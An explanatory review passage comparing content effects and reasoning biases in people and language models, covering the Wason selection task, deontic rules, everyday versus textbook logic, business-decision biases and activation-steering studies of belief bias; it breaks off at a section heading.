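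Familiarity with the rule was an early explanation for why people do better on some selection tasks than others. In 1972, British participants did well on a rule about postage for sealed and unsealed letters, which cost different amounts to send in Britain. Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the result with Americans, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. But people also do well on some unfamiliar rules, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

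### Rival explanations

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn practical schemas for common kinds of situation. The schema for permission links an action to a precondition, and for the drinking rule it comes to four statements:

- If you drink alcohol, you must be at least 21.
- If you don't drink alcohol, you need not be 21.
- If you are at least 21, you may drink alcohol.
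- If you are under 21, you must not drink alcohol.

The police officer should check the beer drinker because of the first statement and the 16-year-old because of the last. The other two statements give no reason to check the soda drinker or the 25-year-old. Someone with this schema gets the right answer even without a general understanding of "if". A rule about letters and numbers does not trigger the schema.

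Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued that evolution should have produced a narrower mechanism, one for detecting cheaters. Cooperation could not have lasted among our ancestors unless they could spot people who took a benefit without meeting the condition for it. In one experiment, men in an imaginary tribe needed a facial tattoo to eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac. Most participants correctly chose to check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, although the rule was new to them.

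Cheater detection and logic give different answers when the rule is reversed to "If a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root". The logically correct choice is now to check the man with the tattoo and the man eating something else, but most people still chose the two possible cheaters. This is good evidence that they were not just applying logic more carefully, but weaker evidence for an evolved mechanism, because a learned permission schema could also lead people to read the reversed rule as the original one. Cosmides reported eight tests of the theory against its rivals and said that all eight favoured it. However, people also do well on safety rules such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where nobody receives a benefit. Cosmides and colleagues later proposed a separate mechanism for hazards.

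Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater questioned in 1994 whether the usual answer to the descriptive task is a mistake. They assumed that people want the most informative card for deciding whether the rule holds. A card's value is how much turning it over is expected to reduce uncertainty, which can be measured in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty.

Take the rule "if p then q", and suppose it is equally likely that every p has a q or that p makes no difference to how often q occurs. The table gives the expected gain from each card, first when p is rare (10% of cards) and q is rare among cards without p (10%), and then when both figures are 50%.

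| Card | Gain when p and q are rare | Gain when p and q are common |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| q | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| not-q | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| not-p | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When p and q are rare, the best two cards to turn over are p and q, the two people usually choose. A not-q card could expose an exception, but most not-q cards would have no p on the back whether or not the rule was true. Oaksford and Chater argued that such rarity is normal outside the laboratory, because most categories cover only a small part of the world. For deontic rules, they added the value of catching violators, which favours checking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

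The calculation assumes that the four cards are a sample from a larger set, but in the standard wording that Sperber and Girotto quote, the rule applies to "these four cards". Turning the q card then cannot help show whether the rule is true or false, so Oaksford and Chater's account works only if people ignore or misread the instruction.

### Checking obedience and testing truth

A more basic objection is that the drinking rule and the card rule pose different logical tasks. A 16-year-old with a beer has broken the drinking rule, which remains in force, whereas a card with a D on one side and a 7 on the other shows that the card rule is false. The police officer must therefore judge each person separately, while someone testing the card rule can stop at the first counterexample. People testing a descriptive rule like the card rule may also wonder whether it allows exceptions, which isn't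 a question when the job is to find offenders.

Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, argued that earlier explanations lacked a good account of what participants take the key expressions to mean. Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, raised the related objection that Cosmides's case for a cheater-detection module depends critically on an assumption about deontic conditionals. Cosmides and Tooby (2007) replied that experiments had repeatedly refuted Fodor's alternative, and they questioned its reliance on a sharp division between logical form and content.

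If the objection is right, some of the gap between the drinking rule and the card rule is not strictly a content effect, because the logical task has changed along with the subject matter. But the kind of rule does not fully explain performance. Sperber and Girotto describe a problem in which a prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. Although this claim is descriptive, 70% of participants correctly chose to check the person of working age and the person without a job. Only 25% solved a version in which the prince said that everyone over 65 was without a job.

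In another experiment that Sperber and Girotto describe, participants checked whether travellers had obeyed a rule requiring cholera immunisation. When the rule was in force, 62% chose the usual correct cards. When the rule had lapsed and the question was whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards, and 71% chose the cards of travellers who might have obeyed, which seems a reasonable way to look for obedience. Sperber and Girotto conclude that people choose whatever the context makes relevant and that the selection task is a poor tool for studying reasoning. Their results are at least a reason not to treat one accuracy figure as a measure of logical ability, in people or in models.

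An overseer may face both kinds of task. Checking an AI agent's actions against a policy is like checking for underage drinkers in a bar. Testing a claim such as "if the model is unsure, it says so" is like testing the card rule, where people tend to look for confirming cases.

### The first comparisons with models

Lampinen and colleagues gave their new card problems to volunteers in the UK and to the five models from their syllogism experiment. Both the volunteers and the models had to choose exactly two cards. The volunteers did not do significantly better than chance overall, and offering a second group a 50p bonus for a correct answer made no significant difference. People who took longer were more accurate. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary or nonsense ones. These participants may have been more careful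 or more able, so the result doesn't show that extra time would have helped the others.

The models were generally more accurate than the people, and they too did better on realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. People's most common mistake was choosing the two cards that fit the rule's two halves, such as D and 3. They also chose both cards from the same half, such as D and F, surprisingly often. Models made both mistakes less often, but they more often chose a card that made the "if" part false, such as F, together with a 3 or a 7. The mix of mistakes depended partly on how the answers were scored. Still, a person's own typical mistake would have been a poor guide to these models' mistakes.

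The realistic rules in that experiment included both social rules and rules about other things, such as plants. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) separated the two in a set of 350 problems. Its four main models, each with about 7 billion parameters, solved roughly 30% of the social problems, compared with about 70% for people in earlier research. Chance was 17%. Like people, the models did better on social rules than on other realistic rules, but a rule's familiarity made no detectable difference. People almost always choose at least one card that bears on the "if" part of the rule, while how often the models did so varied with the problem's content and format.

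Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 12 classic problems, including the card task, ten times each. Most of each model's wrong answers differed from the typical human ones. People find a version of the card task about postage easier, but the models did no better on it. On that version, Google's Bard correctly explained that two letters needed checking, then named only one of them in its answer.

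The experiments show that a model could do better on realistic rules, as people do, without making the same mistake people make. But all these models are now old, so the results provide little evidence of how often current models fail.

### How "not" separates two biases

Wason originally explained the choice of D and 3 as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cases that support a rule. Matching bias also predicts D and 3, because the rule names them. Adding "not" to the rule makes the two explanations predict different cards. In this example from *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026), the cards show 7, 8, b and B.

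| Rule | Correct | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the number is prime, the letter is lowercase. | 7, B | 7, b | 7, b |
| If the number is prime, the letter is not lowercase. | 7, b | 7, B | 7, b |
| If the number is not prime, the letter is lowercase. | 8, B | 8, b | 7, b |
| If the number is not prime, the letter is not lowercase. | 8, b | 8, B | 7, b |

A prime number with a lowercase letter would break the second rule, so the correct cards are 7 and b. Someone looking for cards that support the rule would choose 7 and B, because a prime number with a capital letter fits it. Someone who ignores the "not" would choose 7 and b and be right by accident. Jonathan Evans found in 1972 that about 60% of people get rules of this form right, far more than for the version without "not". This is strong evidence for matching bias in people, and it also means a correct answer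 on such a rule is weak evidence of good reasoning.

### Newer models on deontic and descriptive rules

Abe and colleagues used this design to test nine open-weight models, four of them reasoning models. They wrote 160 problems, with 20 deontic and 20 descriptive problems for each of the four patterns of negation. Models could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained both correct cards and no others. The table gives accuracy with two prompts, neither of which included worked examples. The second prompt added a request for a chain of thought, which the reasoning models, listed first, write by default.

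| Model | Deontic | Descriptive | Deontic, asked for chain of thought | Descriptive, asked for chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% | – | – |
| Gemma3-27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 83.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 43.8% | 10.0% |
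| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 38.8% | 18.8% |

Every model did better on deontic rules, by 5 to 45 points when the prompt had no examples. This was also true when the prompt included one solved problem of each kind. Studies of people also find better performance on deontic rules, though Abe and colleagues did not test people on their problems.

The advantage on deontic rules could come from the word "must", from more meaningful content or from both. The study's descriptive rules pair things arbitrarily, such as multiples of 3 with musical instruments, while many of its deontic rules describe recognisable situations. Testing descriptive rules with meaningful content, like the prince's claim about jobs, would help to separate these explanations.

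The models' results also cannot settle whether people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters. A language model has no evolutionary history of social exchange, so the deontic advantage can arise in a system that did not evolve such a mechanism. But the model learned from text written by people, and if people have the mechanism, that text could reflect its effects.

Asking for a chain of thought had mixed effects. It raised the deontic scores of Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and Gemma3-4B by about 21 points each, but lowered those of the two larger Gemma models by 15. On deontic rules without "not", one of these, Gemma3-12B, already tended to choose both "if" cards, such as "sunny" and "rainy" for a rule about what a guard must do when it is sunny. A chain of thought made this mistake more common. The model chose the irrelevant "if" card 85% of the time, up from 75%, and the "then" card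 that could reveal a violation only 10% of the time, down from 30%.

### Which bias fits the models' mistakes

Choosing a card that makes the "then" part of the rule true is always an error, and the pattern of these errors can help distinguish confirmation bias from matching bias. Confirmation bias predicts that models will often choose the card whatever the rule's wording, while matching bias predicts that they will choose it mainly when the rule names what the card shows. On deontic rules, OLMo 2 32B chose this card 85% of the time when the rule named what the card showed and 2.5% of the time when it did not. The figures were 62.5% and 0% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 52.5% and 7.5% for gpt-oss-20b. These models seem to have been overlooking the "not" in negated rules, and were not systematically looking for confirmation.

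Abe and colleagues conclude that matching bias fits the deontic results better. The evidence is strong for the "then" part of the rule but less uniform for the "if" part, where Gemma3-12B chose the wrong card 55% of the time when the rule did not name it and only 10% when it did. The three most accurate models made almost no mistakes on deontic rules, so neither bias has much to explain in their answers.

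On descriptive rules, all four reasoning models chose wrong cards more often when the rule did not name them, the opposite of what matching bias predicts. On average, they chose the card with a false "if" part 14% of the time when the rule did not name it and 2% when it did. They chose the card with a true "then" part 29% of the time when it was not named and 19% when it was. Abe and colleagues treat this as an exception and note that the models chose these cards much less often than the correct ones.

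Some of these choices may not be mistakes. The example prompt that Abe and colleagues print does not say that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. One of their rules is that if a card does not show a musical note, its other side does not have a word for a feeling. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the official answer is the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models added "Fast". That choice is defensible if the rule is read literally, because the "Fast" side shows no musical note and the other side could have a feeling word.

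The detailed results fit this reading quite well. The four models chose the card with a true "then" part 43% of the time when the "if" part contained "not", and 6% when it did not. They chose the card with a false "if" part in 25% of problems without any "not", where a literal reading can also justify it, and in 2% of the others. The literal reading does not explain all the results, because it also requires that card when only the "if" part contains "not", and the models rarely chose it there. But if it explains even some of the extra choices, the descriptive scores understate how well these models reason, and the deontic advantage is smaller than it looks. Researchers could easily test this by stating what is on each side of the cards.

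### Believable and unbelievable norms

The card task compares deontic rules with other rules, but content can also affect reasoning within the deontic domain. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inferences about what is obligatory or permitted. Some problems agreed with common sense, some contradicted it (for example, with the claim that it is not obligatory to care for your children), and others used nonsense words. One task used single-premise inferences, such as from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to", and the other used syllogisms about norms.

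On the single-premise task, GPT-4o scored 94% when the content agreed with common sense, 87% with nonsense words and 72% when the content contradicted common sense. Three other models also did better on content that agreed with common sense than on content that contradicted it. Ozeki and colleagues report Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, as an exception, but its two scores (88.0% on problems that contradicted common sense and 75.91% on those that agreed with it) appear to be swapped. The other models' percentages imply 220 problems that contradicted common sense and 200 that agreed with it, and Phi-4's percentages match whole numbers of correct answers only if swapped (167 out of 220 and 176 out of 200). Swapping them also reproduces Phi-4's overall score exactly. With that correction, all five models did better when the content agreed with common sense.

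The pattern was weaker for syllogisms. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 scored 4 to 11 points higher on common-sense content, Llama 3.3 70B showed no difference, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 points lower. The published scores do not separate valid from invalid arguments within each type of content, so we cannot tell from them whether the models accepted conclusions because the conclusions were believable.

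The benchmark results also limit how far we can generalize from the card task to other reasoning about norms. GPT-4o did better on syllogisms about norms than on matching ones about knowledge and possibility (78% against 63%), but it did worse on norms in single-premise inferences (84% against 94%). Part of that deficit arises because only the normative set included three patterns whose validity logicians dispute. Some of the scored errors are also debatable. In one problem, the premise was that you must look after your health and the conclusion was that you can choose to. The benchmark counts this as a valid step from obligation to permission. GPT-4o rejected it because "can choose to" implies freedom not to, and many human reviewers would probably agree with GPT-4o.

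## Where models err differently from people

Many models share people's belief bias on syllogisms, but on card problems they often choose different wrong cards than people do. Several 2026 studies tested models for human errors in other kinds of reasoning. Some of these errors appeared, while others were rare or ran in the opposite direction.

### Textbook logic and everyday judgement

Some inferences are valid in textbook logic but hardly anyone would accept them in conversation, while others sound fine but are invalid. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) used both kinds to test four reasoning models and three other models. They asked whether the conclusion followed (yes, no or undetermined) in 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference.

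In four of the patterns, textbook logic and everyday judgement agree, and the reasoning models gave the expected answer every time. The table shows how often models agreed with everyday judgement on the other six.

| Example | Textbook | Everyday | Reasoning models | Others, asked for chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | valid | reject | 1.3% | 40.0% |
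| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | valid | reject | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | invalid | accept | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing. So it might be raining. | invalid | accept | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train. So you may also not take it. | invalid | accept | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | invalid | accept | 2.5% | 41.7% |

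In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. In the blue car example, A is "2 + 2 is 5". The premise is that A is false, so the conditional is true whatever B is, and the inference is valid. But in ordinary speech, "if" suggests a connection between the two halves, and here there is none. The reasoning models almost never rejected inferences of this form, so they agreed with everyday judgement in only 1.3% of answers, or about 3 out of 240.

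By contrast, in the standard logic of permission, "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if you may have only the fruit, so it does not follow that you may have cake. But a host who said this and then refused you the cake would have misled you.

Ozeki and colleagues measure the preference for textbook logic with a formalist-bias score, calculated over the 120 problems on which the two standards disagree:

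FB = share of answers that match the textbook − share that match everyday judgement

Scores range from −1, for a model that always follows everyday judgement, to 1, for one that always follows the textbook. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched the textbook on 83.9% of these problems and everyday judgement on 8.9%, so its score was 0.75. With the basic prompt, the four reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.75, and the other three scored between −0.45 and −0.14.

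A habit of saying "yes" or "no" also affects the score, because everyday judgement accepts the conclusion in 80 of the 120 problems. A program that always said "no" would score 0.33, and one that always said "yes" would score −0.33. Such a habit could not produce gpt-oss-120b's 0.75, but it could account for Llama 3.3 70B's −0.29. Llama may simply have said "yes" too often. When asked for a chain of thought, it agreed with everyday judgement on 93% of the inferences that people supposedly accept, but on only 25% of those they supposedly reject.

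### When following the textbook is an error

Whether this preference is a bias is debatable. With the basic prompt, models judged whether statement B follows from statement A, which in a logic test usually means whether the argument is valid. On that reading, the reasoning models were right to accept the blue car inference, and someone checking a proof would want them to. The basic scores therefore measure which reading a model prefers rather than how often it errs.

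Prompts that removed the ambiguity give better evidence of a fault. One told the models to answer by everyday intuition and consider what people would naturally infer. The OLMo reasoning model went from 0.36 to −0.50 and the Qwen3 one from 0.45 to −0.52, but gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b ended close to zero, so they still followed the textbook about half the time. A prompt that asked for strict formal logic worked much better, bringing all four reasoning models to between 0.86 and 0.99.

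Even the evidence from the everyday prompt depends on what counts as everyday judgement. Ozeki and colleagues based their labels on well-known examples from logic and linguistics rather than asking members of the public. Some of the labels are disputable. For instance, whether permission to take the train includes permission not to take it depends on who is speaking and why.

Still, a model that reads ordinary instructions too literally could misunderstand what its user has allowed. Reading too literally may also explain why reasoning models chose some of the extra cards on descriptive rules.

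### Biases in business decisions

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models from four families on 30 short business decisions, five for each of six well-known human biases. Each decision came in two versions, one of which added a feature that tends to sway people, such as an irrelevant number before an estimate. The models answered each version ten times, on a scale with 7 or 11 options. Testing several settings for how long the models could think brought the total to 12,350 calls.

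The bias score is

s = k × (mean answer with the added feature − mean answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. A score of 0.163 on an 11-point scale is a shift of about 1.6 points. The p-values in the table treat the five items as the sample and include a correction for testing six biases.

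| Bias in people | Mean score | 95% interval | p | Result in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 | Human direction |
| Framing: describing the same options as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 | Reliably reversed |
| Escalation of commitment: past investment keeps a failing project going | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 | Reversed in all seven models, but not reliably across items |
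| Confirmation bias: people favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 | Reversed in all seven models, but not reliably across items |
| Loss aversion: losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 | Reversed in all seven models, but not reliably across items |
| Availability: events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 | Absent |

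Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, and it did so in every model. Framing is the only bias whose reversal is reliable. Each bias was tested with five items, so a single unusual vignette can have a large influence on the result. The interval for loss aversion includes zero, even though its average is the largest in the table.

The study had no human participants, so "human direction" means the direction that earlier research predicts. Not every reversal is clearly a mistake. Kraishan suggests that someone who cared only about expected value would show the same reversal of loss aversion. If so, the two versions of those problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision, so a sensible answer could change between them. The framing result is better evidence of an error, because choosing differently when only the description of the options changes is inconsistent,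 whichever direction the choice shifts.

An auditor working from a list of human biases could miss this fault. If they tested only whether framing sways the model as it sways people, they would find that it doesn't and be reassured.

### Holding on to an earlier answer

*DERELAB* seems to contradict Kraishan's result for confirmation bias. The benchmark tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy. Block A is then presumably on the table, until you learn that it is an exception. The benchmark's problems have longer chains of rules and made-up names such as "Kitylu", so models cannot answer from knowledge of the world. The model must give up its own previous answer.

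The benchmark compares accuracy after two kinds of update, when the model has already answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence

GPT-5.1 was right 97.0% of the time after supporting evidence but only 3.5% of the time after defeating evidence, a gap of 93.5 percentage points. Seventeen of the benchmark's 19 results were significant, but one of those 17 was a gap of only 0.8 percentage points.

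GPT-5.1 was also among Kraishan's models, but its confirmation bias there ran in the opposite direction. "Confirmation bias" refers to different behaviour in the two studies, one on business decisions and the other on withdrawing a conclusion when a rule fails. An overseer can therefore infer little about confirmation bias on one task from a result on the other.

As with syllogisms, a general tendency to answer "yes" could produce the same result, since "yes" is correct when the evidence supports the conclusion and wrong when the evidence defeats it. No people took the test, so we cannot tell whether GPT-5.1 fails to revise its conclusions more often than people do.

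In some of the problems, the models also had to say whether each update strengthened or weakened the claim. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but it answered the main question correctly after only 20.3% of them, so it usually had the information it needed and did not use it. These updates defeated the claim outright, although in ordinary speech a weakened claim may still be true.

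### Whether more thinking helps

Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias when models reasoned, although one would be expected if human biases come from quick, intuitive judgement. The study compared each reasoning model with a closely related model that did not reason, or with the same model with its thinking switched off. The reasoning models' bias scores were on average 0.031 larger in absolute value, but this difference was not reliable (p = .157). Bias also did not reliably fall as the models thought for longer.

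Some of the models did very little thinking. Kraishan set thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 on average at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero, so Kraishan discarded those responses. The experiment therefore cannot show what very long thinking would do.

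In *DERELAB*, extended thinking cut the bias gap of Qwen3-32B from 0.670 to 0.008 on problems about general rules and their exceptions. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 0.668 on the same problems and 0.003 on problems about properties passed down through a hierarchy of categories. Whether reasoning removes the bias seems to depend on both the model and the task.

The studies' results may differ because a model can solve the *DERELAB* problems by tracing the rules step by step, and thinking gives it room to do so. A model making a business estimate has no such procedure for working out how far an irrelevant number has shifted its answer. Neither study tested this explanation.

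Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five items. But the average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

### Probability judgements

People's probability estimates often contradict one another. Before the 2020 US presidential election, a study asked Americans how likely each candidate was to win various states and combinations of states. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions. They ran the model 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

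Donald Trump cannot be more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Ohio. Rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. People committed it in 58.5% of the relevant judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. People rated the combination as more likely than either part in about one judgement in five, and GPT-5 in about one in a thousand. Results for "or" questions were similar.

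Hindsight does not explain GPT-5's advantage. In a version about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, its rate of conjunction fallacies fell to 12.9%.

The rates of "and" errors and "or" errors had a correlation of 0.97 across GPT-5's runs, compared with 0.03 across people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism causes both of GPT-5's errors, though they note that its low error rates may have distorted the correlation. The correlation could also have a simpler explanation, because "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the opposite of "Joe Biden wins both". GPT-5's estimates for the two candidates in a single state added up to almost exactly 100%. If its estimates for these two-state opposites did too, every "or" error about Trump would also be an "and" error about Biden, and the two rates would automatically rise and fall together.

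The comparison of correlations is also uneven because the 553 runs all come from one model, and the demographic details made little difference to its errors, so the runs do not vary as 553 people do.

### Similar mistakes on different problems

People and models may make the same kind of mistake in different places. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. For each wrong answer, they searched for a short program that would produce it, usually by changing a few lines of a correct solution.

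The most common mistake in both people and models was relying on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the shape that differed from the others red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Both groups also tended to use rules simpler than the correct one.

Success rates across 400 puzzles correlated only weakly between people and models (0.30 to 0.34), so the two often found different puzzles hard. Correlations between models were higher (0.49 to 0.82), but three of the four "models" were gpt-oss-120b at different levels of effort. The models' mistakes more often involved unnecessary arithmetic (10–16% of errors, against about 5% for people), while people more often skipped a step of drawing or recolouring. These error comparisons cover only the wrong answers for which the search found a matching program,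 which were about half of the human errors and 52–63% of the models' errors.

Outside the classic tasks, anchoring and the use of over-simple rules are the best-supported errors that models share with people. Some models also stick to earlier conclusions, but without human data we cannot say how closely this resembles what people do. GPT-5 almost never commits the most blatant form of the conjunction fallacy but still commits the milder one. The reversed framing effect and the over-literal reading of everyday language look more like errors specific to models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* describes an earlier study in which many of GPT-3.5's mistakes also looked more like this kind of error, such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

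### Why an odd error is easier to notice

Two of the strongest models tested in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) answered simple questions about cause and effect more accurately than people did, and their answers resembled people's less closely. The study gave the questions to 142 people and 46 models. One question says that the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asks whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often wrongly chose "warmer", perhaps because they assumed that the stove must matter if the question mentions it. People averaged 71% across the questions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

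In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again, and participants justified their wrong answers. Someone who would have said "warmer" has no reason to question a model that says the same. The blue car inference clashes with what most readers expect, so they have a reason to check the steps. People may therefore more easily notice errors they would not make themselves, although none of these studies asked people to review a model's work.

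This advantage disappears when the reviewer has no expectation about the answer, as in a long calculation or an unfamiliar subject. Surprise is also an unreliable sign of faulty reasoning. The blue car inference is valid in classical logic, so a reviewer who rejected it because it sounds absurd would be making the same mistake as someone who rejects a valid syllogism with an unbelievable conclusion.

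## Why a believable conclusion looks valid to a model

Lampinen and colleagues propose imitation as one explanation for belief bias in language models. Models learn by predicting text, much of it written by people who are prone to the same bias, so they may learn to repeat those people's mistakes.

Their other explanation is that most of the text a model has to predict is believable, so relying on what is generally true improves its predictions. This could produce the bias even if nobody had made a mistake. People may have acquired the bias for a similar reason, since they mostly reason about familiar situations, where their beliefs are a good guide.

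Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest a more specific version of the second explanation. Valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises too, so the training text contains few like the one about dolphins living in the desert. Training on it would then do little to teach a model that validity and truth are different. They did not examine any training text to test this conjecture.

The signal detection figures for Qwen2.5-32B give an idea of how strong the association would have to be. A reasoner that wants to be right as often as possible should say "valid" more readily when it expects more of the arguments to be valid. Its best threshold is

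c = −ln(odds that the argument is valid) ÷ d′

The first section approximated this model's answers with a d′ of 2.6 and a c of −0.95 for plausible conclusions and +0.95 for implausible ones. These values correspond to odds of e^(0.95 × 2.6), or about 12 to 1, so the model answers roughly like a careful reasoner who expects 12 in 13 arguments with plausible conclusions to be valid, but only 1 in 13 of those with implausible conclusions. In the test, about 38% of the arguments with plausible conclusions were valid, as were about 46% of those with implausible conclusions. Such expectations might be reasonable for textbooks and encyclopedias, though nobody seems to have measured the proportions there. They also fit both explanations, because a model that copied biased people could end up with the same threshold.

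### What an experiment on training data could show

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training identical small models from scratch on text about an invented world. They would generate the text with a program, so they would control which facts are true, which arguments appear and whether anyone in the text reasons badly.

| Training text | Prediction if models copy mistakes | Prediction if models learn that good arguments have true conclusions |
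|---|---|---|
| No reasoning mistakes, but valid arguments nearly always have true conclusions | No belief bias | Belief bias |
| Belief-biased mistakes, but valid arguments have true and false conclusions equally often | Belief bias | Little or no belief bias |

The first row is the cleaner test because, in the second, the mistakes themselves create a link between true conclusions and the arguments accepted in the text.

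No published experiment appears to have done this for belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues call for experiments that change the training data or objective, and acknowledge that their results do not show which features of the data matter. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came closest in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, but they considered pretraining on different texts too costly. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and good responses.

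Itzhak and colleagues tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, but the groups were loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and by instruction data 0.028.

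Before instruction tuning, T5 and OLMo both had belief bias scores close to zero, perhaps because they could barely do the task. After their original tuning, T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments and OLMo scored −0.32. A negative score means the reverse of the human bias. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias, so tuning seems to have brought out a tendency that was already there. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases, which is compatible with this interpretation. Lampinen and colleagues also found content effects in models with no instruction tuning.

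But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the swap cannot show that the text caused the difference. Even if the text was the cause, the reason could be either that it contained human mistakes or that it had too few valid arguments with false conclusions.

### The directions for "valid" and "plausible"

Researchers can also study what happens inside a trained model when it judges a believable argument. At each layer of processing, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

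Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for "valid" in ten open-weight models as follows:

1. They asked the model to judge syllogisms and recorded its activation at the last token before the answer.
2. They averaged the activations for the arguments it called valid, and separately for those it called invalid.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first.

The researchers formed the groups from the model's own answers, correct or not, because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid. They repeated the procedure for "plausible" with 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", which the model had to call true or false.

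To test whether these directions affect the answers, the researchers used activation steering. They added the "valid" direction when the model was about to say "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to say "valid". Steering reversed nearly every answer in some late layers but almost none in early layers. Steering with the "plausible" direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

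The directions for "valid" and "plausible" were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Between these two it averaged 0.53 to 0.64 (an angle of 50 to 58 degrees) in the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The team also compared "valid" with directions from two control tasks, one on whether a request was harmless and one on whether one term was broader than another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

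Some of this overlap could come from the method. A biased model is more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion is plausible. For Qwen2.5-32B, the published percentages imply that 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would then pick up some plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately. The method cannot explain all of the overlap, because the directions were about as similar when the models wrote out their reasoning first and sorted the arguments with little bias.

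The controls also don't establish what the two directions have in common. "Valid" and "true" both express approval of a claim in a way that "harmless" and "broader" do not. A control such as judging whether a sum is correct would help show whether the overlap is specific to plausibility or reflects a general sense of "correct".

### Does the overlap cause the bias?

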